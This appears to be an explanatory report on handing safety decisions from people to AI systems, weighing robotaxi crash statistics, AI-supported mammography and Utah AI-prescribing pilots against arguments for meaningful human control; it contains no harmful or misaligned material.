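# Risk transfer from humans to machines: what reliance on AI for safety asks of users and society

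## What is handed over when AI takes on a safety task

A safety task is a decision or action meant to prevent or limit harm, such as braking for a pedestrian, screening a scan for cancer or deciding whether to approve a command that could do serious damage. AI systems now perform many such tasks, alone or alongside people. Risk transfer here means handing a machine the decisions that reduce a risk. Insurers use the term more narrowly, for passing on a financial loss. After the handover, people usually still have to supervise the machine, maintain it, take over when it fails and answer for what it did.

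A woman is travelling across a city by car when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. If she is driving, she sees the pedestrian and brakes. If a driving system is steering and braking, she still sits in the driver's seat, but her job is to watch the road and take over if the system misses the pedestrian. If she is in the back of a robotaxi, a driverless taxi, nobody in the vehicle has any part in the braking.

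| | She drives | She supervises | She rides in a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to brake | The driver | The driving system, unless she steps in | The driving software, within limits its developer set |
| Exposure to harm | Driver and pedestrian | Supervisor and pedestrian | Passenger and pedestrian |
| The duty to answer | The driver | She answers for how she supervised, the developer for how the system performed | The company that built and runs the taxi |
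| The financial loss | The driver or her insurer | Depends on law, contract and insurance | Usually the company or its insurer |

Each of the four rows can change without the others. When the woman switches on a driving system, the decision to brake passes to a machine, but the pedestrian is still at risk of being hit. A legislature could make the developer answer for every crash under supervision without requiring any change to its software. The robotaxi company could stop serving the streets around schools, which would change who faces harm and leave the other three rows as they are. Financial loss is the easiest to transfer. The woman who drives herself has already passed most of hers to an insurer, while keeping the decision, the chance of injury and the duty to explain herself.

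*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) gives a commercial example of this kind of financial transfer. Microsoft promised users of two of its AI tools, GitHub Copilot and the Azure OpenAI Service, that it would pay their legal costs if a court found that work they made with the tools infringed copyright. A guarantor can pay someone's legal bill but can't take over their broken leg, so a transfer of risk in the insurer's sense may leave the physical risk with the person who already bore it.

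The duty to answer for harm has several parts that ordinary speech does not distinguish. Douglas and colleagues separate accountability, the duty to explain why something happened, from blameworthiness, which opens a person to moral rebuke, and from liability, the duty to compensate. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, its developer owes an explanation immediately. The developer is to blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances, and if effective ways of reducing the risk existed that it did not use or that did not work. Establishing this requires an investigation. In October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who was then hit by a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, so even the question of what caused the injuries involved two vehicles. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody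 can fairly be blamed for it.

### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a likely small harm can outweigh an unlikely large one. The product is useful for comparing machines with people, but it doesn't show who is harmed. In an invented example, human drivers in a town injure 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and a robotaxi fleet covering the same trips would injure 20 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 65, but five more pedestrians would be injured each year.

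Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, argue that a definition based on probability and severity is not enough for assessing and reducing the risks of AI. They add an analysis from disaster research, which divides risk into hazard (the source of the harm), exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them). For the robotaxi, the hazard is software that misjudges a scene. Everyone on the streets it serves is exposed, and a cyclist is much more vulnerable than a passenger wearing a seat belt. A better driving system lowers only the hazard. Reducing exposure and vulnerability takes other measures, such as closing a street to the fleet or building a protected cycle lane. Zanotti and colleagues point out that even a minimal hazard can create a high risk when exposure is high. This applies directly to software that a company installs in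 thousands of cars at once.

Douglas and colleagues use three roles from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: the decision-maker, who chooses whether and how to run a risk; the beneficiary, who gains from it; and the risk-exposed, whom it may harm. A woman driving alone on an empty road holds all three roles, and if she crashes into a ditch, she is accountable only to herself. If a pedestrian appears, he is also exposed to the risk but has no part in the decision or the benefit.

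With a robotaxi, the roles are divided among more people. The developer decides how the car drives, while the passenger both benefits from the ride and bears its risk. Douglas and colleagues, following the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, call this relationship paternalistic, though the label does not fit exactly because the developer also benefits by collecting fares. A pedestrian bears risk from a ride that others control and benefit from. Economists call this a negative externality, meaning a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. It also raises the concern of moral hazard, because someone who gains from a risk without bearing it has less reason to be careful. A regulator who decides whether robotaxis may use the roads determines who benefits and who bears the risk, without doing either.

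Douglas and colleagues think it matters ethically that the pedestrian had no say. They draw on work by Maheshwari and Nyholm, which holds that imposing a risk amounts to domination when three conditions are met: the exposed person depends on the decision-maker, the decision-maker has more power, and no effective rule or procedure limits how that power can be used. The passenger is not dominated, because she chose the ride and the developer is accountable to her. Other road users made no such choice. Short of campaigning for a ban, they cannot keep the cars off their streets, and traffic law only partly constrains the developer.

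Pedestrians have no veto over human drivers either, and nobody normally calls a neighbour's driving licence domination, so the lack of consent cannot be the whole complaint. Handing driving to AI does concentrate the decisions, because one developer sets the behaviour of a whole fleet, whereas a town's human drivers make their own choices at each crossing, and most of them are pedestrians at other times of day. Whether that concentration is worse depends on what constrains the developer, and a single company is in some ways easier to constrain than a hundred thousand motorists.

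### One person's risk, another person's danger

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between *risk* and *danger* describes the difference between passenger and pedestrian more exactly. He called possible damage a risk when a person attributes it to their own decision, and a danger when it comes from outside, whatever they decide. *Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021) gives the example of a smoker, who may accept a high risk from cigarettes and still object to less harmful air pollution, because smoking is the smoker's own choice and the pollution is someone else's.

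In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI. A practitioner who uses an AI system takes a risk, while the people affected by the resulting decision face a danger. With the supervised car, one act creates both. When the woman switches on the driving system to arrive less tired, she takes a risk by accepting a small chance of a crash in return for a benefit to herself. The same chance of a crash is a danger to a motorcyclist in the next lane, who gets nothing for it and cannot switch the system off.

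Paaßen and colleagues add two conditions for taking a risk in this sense: knowing about it and being free to decide otherwise. In their example, a sixteenth-century sailor who signs on to cross the Atlantic knowing about pirates takes a risk, while a slave forced aboard the same ship faces a danger. The robotaxi passenger falls somewhere in between. She was free to take a bus, but if she does not know in which conditions the software performs poorly, she has only partly accepted the risk by booking.

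The distinction also applies to refusing machines, so neither using them nor refusing them is free of risk. In Luhmann's example, once people can buy umbrellas, getting wet becomes the result of a decision not to carry one. Likewise, once a car maker offers automatic braking that works, a driver who refuses it takes a risk and puts pedestrians in danger.

Luhmann also makes a much stronger claim, that no rational argument can persuade the affected party that a risk is negligible. On this view, people living near the site of a planned power plant will not accept it, however small the probability of an accident. This goes too far as a prediction, since people do live beside power plants and many of them have come to accept them. But it is a sound warning against trying to settle the matter with injury statistics alone, because the developer and the motorcyclist can agree on the statistics and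 still disagree about whether the developer may impose the risk.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use the term "loop" to describe what remains for people to do. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) sets out the general usage. A human *in the loop* is directly involved in the process, a human *on the loop* oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a human *out of the loop* is absent from it. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines the terms more precisely for weapons. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does so with no human input. The report also treats some supervised weapons as effectively out of the loop because the supervision is so limited.

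Driving researchers used the term "out of the loop" for years without agreeing on what it meant. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) proposes definitions developed through working groups from Europe, North America and Japan. The definitions depend on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how far she is monitoring the situation. A driver who steers and watches the road is in the loop. If the system steers and she watches, she is on the loop. If the system steers and she reads her messages, she is out of the loop, although she is still in the driver's seat and may still be held responsible for a crash.

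The work left to people depends on the arrangement. A person in the loop makes or approves each decision, which takes time. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, note that this review can cause harmful delay in an emergency. A person on the loop monitors the system and takes over when needed. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in a clinical trial and passes the cases it cannot handle to a person, such as when it is unclear how serious an effect is. They recommend this arrangement for low-risk systems. A supervised car fits their scheme poorly because the person is on the loop even though a failure can be fatal, and the system may not warn the person when it has failed to detect something.

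When nobody is in or on the loop, people do their work before and after the trip. Engineers set limits in advance, such as a rule that the car may never ignore a traffic sign. Technicians clean sensors and maintain brakes, and after a collision, investigators work out what went wrong. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, calls the investigators' kind of work *after the loop*. It also warns that many people who use these phrases never say which loop they mean.

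*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It describes a control loop as sensing, deciding and intervening repeatedly until the goal is met. Most systems contain several of these loops, and a person can lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. A robotaxi passenger gives up control of the brakes but still chooses where she is going. Company staff are also outside the braking loop, but they are in the loop that decides which streets the fleet serves and when its software changes. A pedestrian is in neither loop, so a company's assurance that humans remain in control can be true even though he has none.

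### The argument in steps

The concern about risk transfer can be set out as five premises.

1. An AI system takes over a safety task that people used to perform.
2. The people around it adapt their behaviour to its presence.
3. Over time they come to depend on it.
4. Their duties change from acting to supervising and governing.
5. Existing forms of oversight and accountability, which grew up around people who acted, may not fit those new duties.

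If all five hold, a machine can do its task well while the arrangement around it becomes less safe than it looks, or less fair to the people it exposes to risk.

The premises need different kinds of support. The claim that duties change follows almost directly from the meaning of the loop, because someone who stops braking but still has a job to do must be doing something else. Adaptation and dependence are claims about behaviour, so evidence could refute them. Adaptation might also be for the better, since a driver who no longer has to keep the car in its lane might watch the junctions more closely.

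Dependence is the hardest of the five to define because the word covers two conditions. In one, a pedestrian depends on a robotaxi's developer from the first day of service because the developer has power over the pedestrian's safety. In the other, a driver who has supervised an automated system for ten years may depend on it because she can no longer drive well without it. Better rules can reduce the first kind of dependence but will not restore the driver's lost skill.

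The argument depends most on the premise about fit, which is also the most hedged. If courts, regulators and employers can adjust to supervisory work as they adjusted to earlier machines, the shift is little more than a change of occupation.

People who accept much of this still draw opposing conclusions. Some think a machine should make any safety decision that it makes better than people do. Others think a person should keep effective control of such decisions, because someone must be able to understand, correct and answer for them. A third group argues that assigning a human overseer often protects the institution instead of the public, so institutions themselves should bear the duty of oversight. Ben Green proposed this shift for government algorithms in 2022.

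## The case for giving safety decisions to machines that perform better

People who want machines to take over safety decisions argue that if a machine causes less harm than the person it would replace, keeping the person in the job leads to avoidable deaths. In that case, they say, the duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid hurting others, should pass from the driver or doctor to whoever builds and runs the machine. Their argument assumes that causing less harm is reason enough for a handover, which is a moral claim, and that some machines already cause less harm than people, which is a factual one.

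### Why a safer machine would make human driving wrong

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) draw stronger conclusions than engineers usually do from the engineers' promise that driverless cars will save lives. They argue that selling driverless cars is unethical while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but that once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, driving by hand becomes unethical and the law should eventually forbid it.

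Sparrow and Howard's argument depends on the danger to people outside the car. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it. Society tolerates the danger that drivers impose because it wants the transport. Sparrow and Howard take the strong public support for drink-driving laws as a sign that people resent any danger beyond what the journey requires. Once a car contains a system that drives more safely than its owner, an owner who takes the wheel adds unnecessary danger and becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". On this argument, pedestrians, who have no say over either kind of driver, gain a great deal from the switch to machines.

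One difficulty is that governments could already save many lives by fitting every car with a speed limiter, and the public has not asked them to. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, whereas a driverless car frees them from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for those who refuse it. They may be right about public opinion, but the moral inconsistency remains, because if needless risk to others makes driving by hand wrong, it also makes driving without a limiter wrong.

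Another difficulty is deciding which human the machine has to outperform. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a machine can be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose that nine drivers in ten each cause one crash over some long distance and the tenth causes eleven, for an average of two. A machine that causes 1.5 crashes over the same distance would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than nine of the ten.

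A consequentialist, who judges a policy by its total effects, would introduce the machine immediately. Someone who thinks each person has a claim not to be used for others' benefit might object on behalf of the nine, who would face a higher risk in the machine than when driving themselves. Sparrow and Howard argue that public policy should compare the machine with the average driver. Waiting for a machine that beats the best driver would endanger many people to spare a few, and they expect engineers to build one soon anyway. The average is the right comparison for the pedestrian, who can't choose who is driving towards him. But it does not justify banning a careful driver who is still safer than the machine, because she adds no risk by continuing to drive.

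Sparrow and Howard limit the argument to cars that need no human supervisor, because they think handing over only part of the driving is unsafe. They expect an ordinary person watching a system that is 99.9% reliable to stop paying attention, and they cite estimates that someone whose attention has lapsed needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than thirty, to grasp the situation again.

Responsibility would then move from drivers to manufacturers as well. Cars that run the same software have, in effect, the same driver, so Sparrow and Howard hold the engineering team responsible for all their crashes, ethically if not legally. They expect the courts to push in the same direction. A person hurt by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to drive when a safer system was available, or could sue the manufacturer for offering manual control at all. Manufacturers would buy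 insurance in place of owners, and some legislatures have already begun to make manufacturers responsible by law.

### Waymo's crash record

In 2017, driverless cars that outperformed human drivers were still a forecast. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

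| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

People outside Waymo's cars benefit at least as much as anyone else. Waymo publishes the counts for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The counts in the first three rows are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its estimated number of crashes avoided.

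For the comparison, Waymo's researchers calculate a human crash rate from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, on the kinds of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways. They then weight the human rate by where the robotaxis drive, because crashes per mile tend to be more frequent in a dense city centre than in a quiet district.

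Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed cars are counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed cars, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car also appears in its company's records as one crashed car in 100 miles. Comparing that figure with human crashes per mile would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its robotaxis.

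American regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, while Waymo must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to account for unreported ones. Without this correction, the reduction in such crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

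The 95% figure is the most striking but the least precise, because it compares only three crashes with an expected 58. Chance alone could produce three crashes even if the true long-run number were as high as nine, a reduction of about 85%. The count may also be incomplete. A crash counts only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and Waymo lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. Even if late reports doubled the count to six, the reduction would still be about 90%.

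### Objections to the record

Quartz, summarising coverage in the *Los Angeles Times*, lists the main complaints: much of the data comes from Waymo or studies done with it, the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are too rare to give large counts.

Waymo can answer the first complaint by pointing out that it files its crash reports with the federal road safety regulator and publishes the case numbers, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. Its methods have also appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo's (2026) June update quoted Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, who said that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. Insurance claims offer another check, since people with claims have a strong incentive to file them. A study with the reinsurer Swiss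 Re covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars. Waymo took part in that study too. The open data make a false crash count hard to sustain, but an independent team might choose a different benchmark, and critics are right to want an independent analysis.

The objection about mapped roads does more to limit where the result applies than to weaken it. The human benchmark comes from the same areas, so easy streets can't explain the gap. But the comparison covers no freeways and no city with much snow, so the 95% figure can't be assumed to hold in a Minnesota town. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Someone who favors giving safety decisions to machines that perform better can accept these limits and support handing over driving one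 city at a time.

Waymo's benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The company says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody records how many miles they drive. Its record therefore meets the lower of Sparrow and Howard's two standards, the average driver, but provides less evidence about how its cars compare with the best drivers. The insurance comparison with recent cars comes slightly closer to testing that.

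Some of the miles were driven with nobody in the car, so there was no occupant to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbags also fell by 82%. When a car meets a confusing scene, a remote worker can supply information about it. The safety record therefore depends on both the software and the staff, and a rival that copied the software but cut the staff could not count on the same results.

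The gains vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. The smaller gain fits Sparrow and Howard's observation that most collisions in early trials happened when a driverless car stopped where human drivers did not expect it to. Crash counts also exclude failures that hurt nobody directly, such as the stoppage in San Francisco that left Waymo's cars standing in the road.

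More travel, or less care by other road users around a machine, could in theory cancel the benefit. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% for extra travel to do this, which it considers unrealistic. This understates its case, because if a robotaxi has about a fifth of the human crash rate, the fleet would have to drive about five miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes returned to their old level.

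### Driver assistance and breast screening

Most drivers encounter automation as a system that brakes or steers while they remain in charge. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) measured the effect of these driver-assistance systems using nine years of records on every registered car and every accident in Texas. The data distinguish between versions of the same model that come with different equipment. The paper found that the systems cut a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14%, and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by roughly a third.

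The larger effect on fatal single-vehicle accidents makes sense if many of them begin with a driver drifting off the road, because a machine can correct that mistake without interpreting other people's behaviour. The study is observational, so its conclusions depend on how well the analysis separates the effect of the equipment from the kind of person who buys it. Maheshri and colleagues present the finding as early evidence for vehicle automation and hope it will spur interest in fully autonomous cars. It more directly supports the more modest conclusion that a machine can reduce harm by compensating for a person's lapses while the person keeps driving. The Texas result does not refute Sparrow and Howard's warning about supervisors who stop watching, because that warning concerns systems that do nearly all the driving.

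Medicine has evidence from a randomised trial, which largely avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to use the machine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. After exclusions, 53,043 women remained in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists read each scan in the comparison group, as is usual practice. In the AI group, the system sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

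ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected. Finding more cancers is not a clear benefit by itself, because screening can pick up slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed the woman. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. If the system missed more dangerous tumours, the number of interval cancers would rise.

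The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a fall in interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nonetheless described a 12% reduction, which overstates the result.

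The evidence on detection is firmer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. The improvement held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancer, but not for cancer still confined to the ducts or lobules where it began.

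The Swedish hospitals let the AI decide how many radiologists would look at each scan, but at least one still looked at every scan. MASAI is therefore strong evidence for replacing the second reader in many cases, but it did not test replacing both readers.

### How much evidence justifies a handover

A test of a fuller handover began in Utah in October 2026. Nolla Health, a New York company, runs an app that analyses photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history and prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor checks each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards.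 Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that this stage covers the first 500 prescriptions, while KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, reports that it covers roughly the next 500 patients. In the third stage, doctors review only a sample.

Suppose the doctors find no errors at all. How good must the system be? If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

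(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A first stage with no errors would therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. If doctors reviewed 500 prescriptions without finding a mistake, that limit would fall to 0.6%, and at 600 it would be 0.5%. The true rate could be far lower. But a system that got 3 in every 100 prescriptions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of completing the first stage without an error.

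The calculation assumes that the reviewing doctor notices every error and that later patients resemble the early ones. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the software got every one of those cases right, and if they were like live patients, the limit would fall to 0.03%.

Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does and how often doctors make the same one. A wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong heart drug, so acne is a sensible place to start. A comparison with doctors is harder to find. Utah receives monthly reports on the number of patients and the outcomes the company has observed, but the argument for handing over decisions depends on the machine doing better than the person, and a low error rate can't establish that without a human rate to compare it with.

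Another Utah pilot sets explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, prescription-renewal software from a company called Legion must agree with a physician in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The software could meet these marks even if its true disagreement rate were higher than they imply. Four disagreements in the first 250 requests would pass, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 3.6%. Nine in the next 1,000 would also pass, and that is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%.

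Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that after the early stages of such schemes, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A simple calculation supports the concern. If an update pushed a system's error rate up to 2% and a doctor checked 20 cases a week, the first week's sample would have only about a one-in-three chance of including an error. Sampling would eventually catch a lasting problem, but only after it had affected more patients.

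Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board has also objected. In April 2026 the board urged Utah to suspend an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. His position is compatible with the case for machines, since he asks only for proof of performance. The state involved members of the licensing board in designing the later Nolla pilot.

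The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) places the duty where defenders of handovers want it. The twelve-month contract makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and the company's terms of use may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The state declines to endorse the technology.

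Showing that a machine is safe takes far more evidence when the harms are rarer and more serious. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about twelve and a half years. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

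Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's growth has shortened the time needed to drive the same number of miles. At the 4 million miles a week it reported in June 2026, the company covers 275 million miles in about sixteen months, but 8.8 billion would still take more than forty years.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is just short of the 275 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Kalra and Paddock's assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its category of serious injury or worse and publishes no separate figure for them, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. That category contains only about three crashes, so Waymo's count includes at most about three fatal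 ones. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the same distance, but that rate includes freeways and lorries, so it fits city streets poorly.

The method also requires the system being tested to stay the same. Jones (2025), discussing the RAND report in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who states the assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo changes its software and enters new cities, and it pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few in each group. Strictly, the count restarts with each substantial change. In practice, a long record across many versions is also evidence about how the company tests updates, and a regulator has to rely on that testing when the next update arrives.

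The case that machines reduce deaths therefore rests on indirect evidence. Serious-injury and fatal crashes share many causes, and a robotaxi does not drive drunk or text. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo designed and ran the test itself, so it is weaker evidence than the road record.

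Defenders of early handovers add that waiting also harms people. Waymo cites a separate RAND study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting for much safer ones. In its model, early release prevented more harm. The result assumes that the cars are already safer when they are released, but Kalra and Paddock had shown that road testing alone could not establish this for deaths in advance. A regulator who follows the model therefore has to accept that evidence about the rarest harms will come from using the cars among the public, most of whom did not volunteer for a test.

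## The case for keeping a person in control of safety decisions

People who favor human control of safety decisions argue that some decisions need a person who can understand them, stop them and answer for them, however well a machine performs on average. They can hold this view and still accept every figure in Waymo's crash record, which counts harms over millions of miles. A cyclist hit by a robotaxi wants to know why the car took that risk with her, who thought it acceptable and who could have stopped it. The fact that the cars hit fewer cyclists than human drivers do doesn't answer any of these questions.

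Reducing total harm can also leave some people worse off, as with the robotaxi fleet that injured fewer people overall but more pedestrians. Suppose a hospital lets software read head scans and discharge low-risk patients by itself. The number of people it wrongly sends home with bleeding around the brain falls from 20 a year to 12. But among the 100 patients with such bleeding who walk in rather than arrive on a trolley, the number rises from two to ten. The hospital still owes those walk-in patients a justification, even though it makes fewer of these errors overall.

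People who favor the machine would be partly right to say that the hospital needs more detailed statistics. But someone has to think of comparing walk-in patients with other patients, and decide what to do if saving eight people overall means putting others at greater risk.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in need of help outside, but can't make himself leave the house, fails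 the first requirement. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapts both requirements to it.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Whether it does depends on what it would do if things were different. For example, it would keep a patient in hospital if there were a reason to, and would not keep him on that account if the reason were absent. Good results alone can't establish this. In one example, image software distinguishes wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background, so it would mistake a husky standing in snow for a wolf.

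Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present when harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, yet responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

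### A patient sent home

Suppose a man comes to the hypothetical hospital at night with a headache after a fall, and the software sends him home with a brain bleed.

In one version of the story, the software has learned a shortcut, which is to give higher scores to scans from a portable scanner. Staff use that scanner for patients too ill to move, so its scans show bleeds more often. The man walked to the main scanner and got a low score. If the same bleed had been scanned on the portable one, he would have stayed in hospital. This arrangement fails tracking, because the decision depended on which scanner was used. It can still pass tracing, because responsibility traces to the head of the department. She has the training to understand the software and has accepted that she will answer for the discharges, and she never acted on a test report she had that describes the shortcut.

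In another version, the software responds to the right things, such as signs of bleeding, blood-thinning medicine and whether anyone is at home to watch the patient. It misses one rare kind of bleed, which this man has. Tracking requires reasonable reliability, so software that rarely misses a bleed can still meet this condition. The developer's engineers know about the weakness but consider discharges the hospital's responsibility. The doctors accept that responsibility but believe the software detects every kind of bleed. The arrangement fails tracing because nobody both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for its consequences. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders.

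A hospital can't establish meaningful human control just by writing a doctor's name on a form. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) illustrates this with the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a human test driver on board. Arbitrarily naming the driver or a software engineer as the responsible person would not have met the tracing condition for such control. Whoever holds that role needs suitable training and a system that makes it possible to act.

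Tracking is partly a requirement for reliability, so people who favour better machines have good reason to accept it. If the hospital replaced its portable scanner, the shortcut might stop working, and the system's good record would end. Tracing also requires a person who knew enough beforehand to prevent the harm, and greater accuracy can't meet that requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven emphasise prevention over finding someone to blame afterwards.

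Passing both tests doesn't make a system good. An indiscriminate weapon can pass both when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, since it does what the commander wants and it's clear who is responsible. A separate difficulty, raised by Kozlovski, is that the relevant reasons may not favour one action over another. Keeping the man overnight protects him from an undetected bleed, but exposes him to hospital infections and takes a bed from someone else. If neither choice is clearly better, requiring the software to respond to reasons doesn't determine which it should make.

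### What an overseer needs

A hospital that uses AI to decide whether patients can go home might put a doctor in or on the loop at night. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. The difference matters when another emergency calls the doctor away. A patient the AI has cleared to leave must wait for her approval if she is in the loop, but can go home without her review if she is on it.

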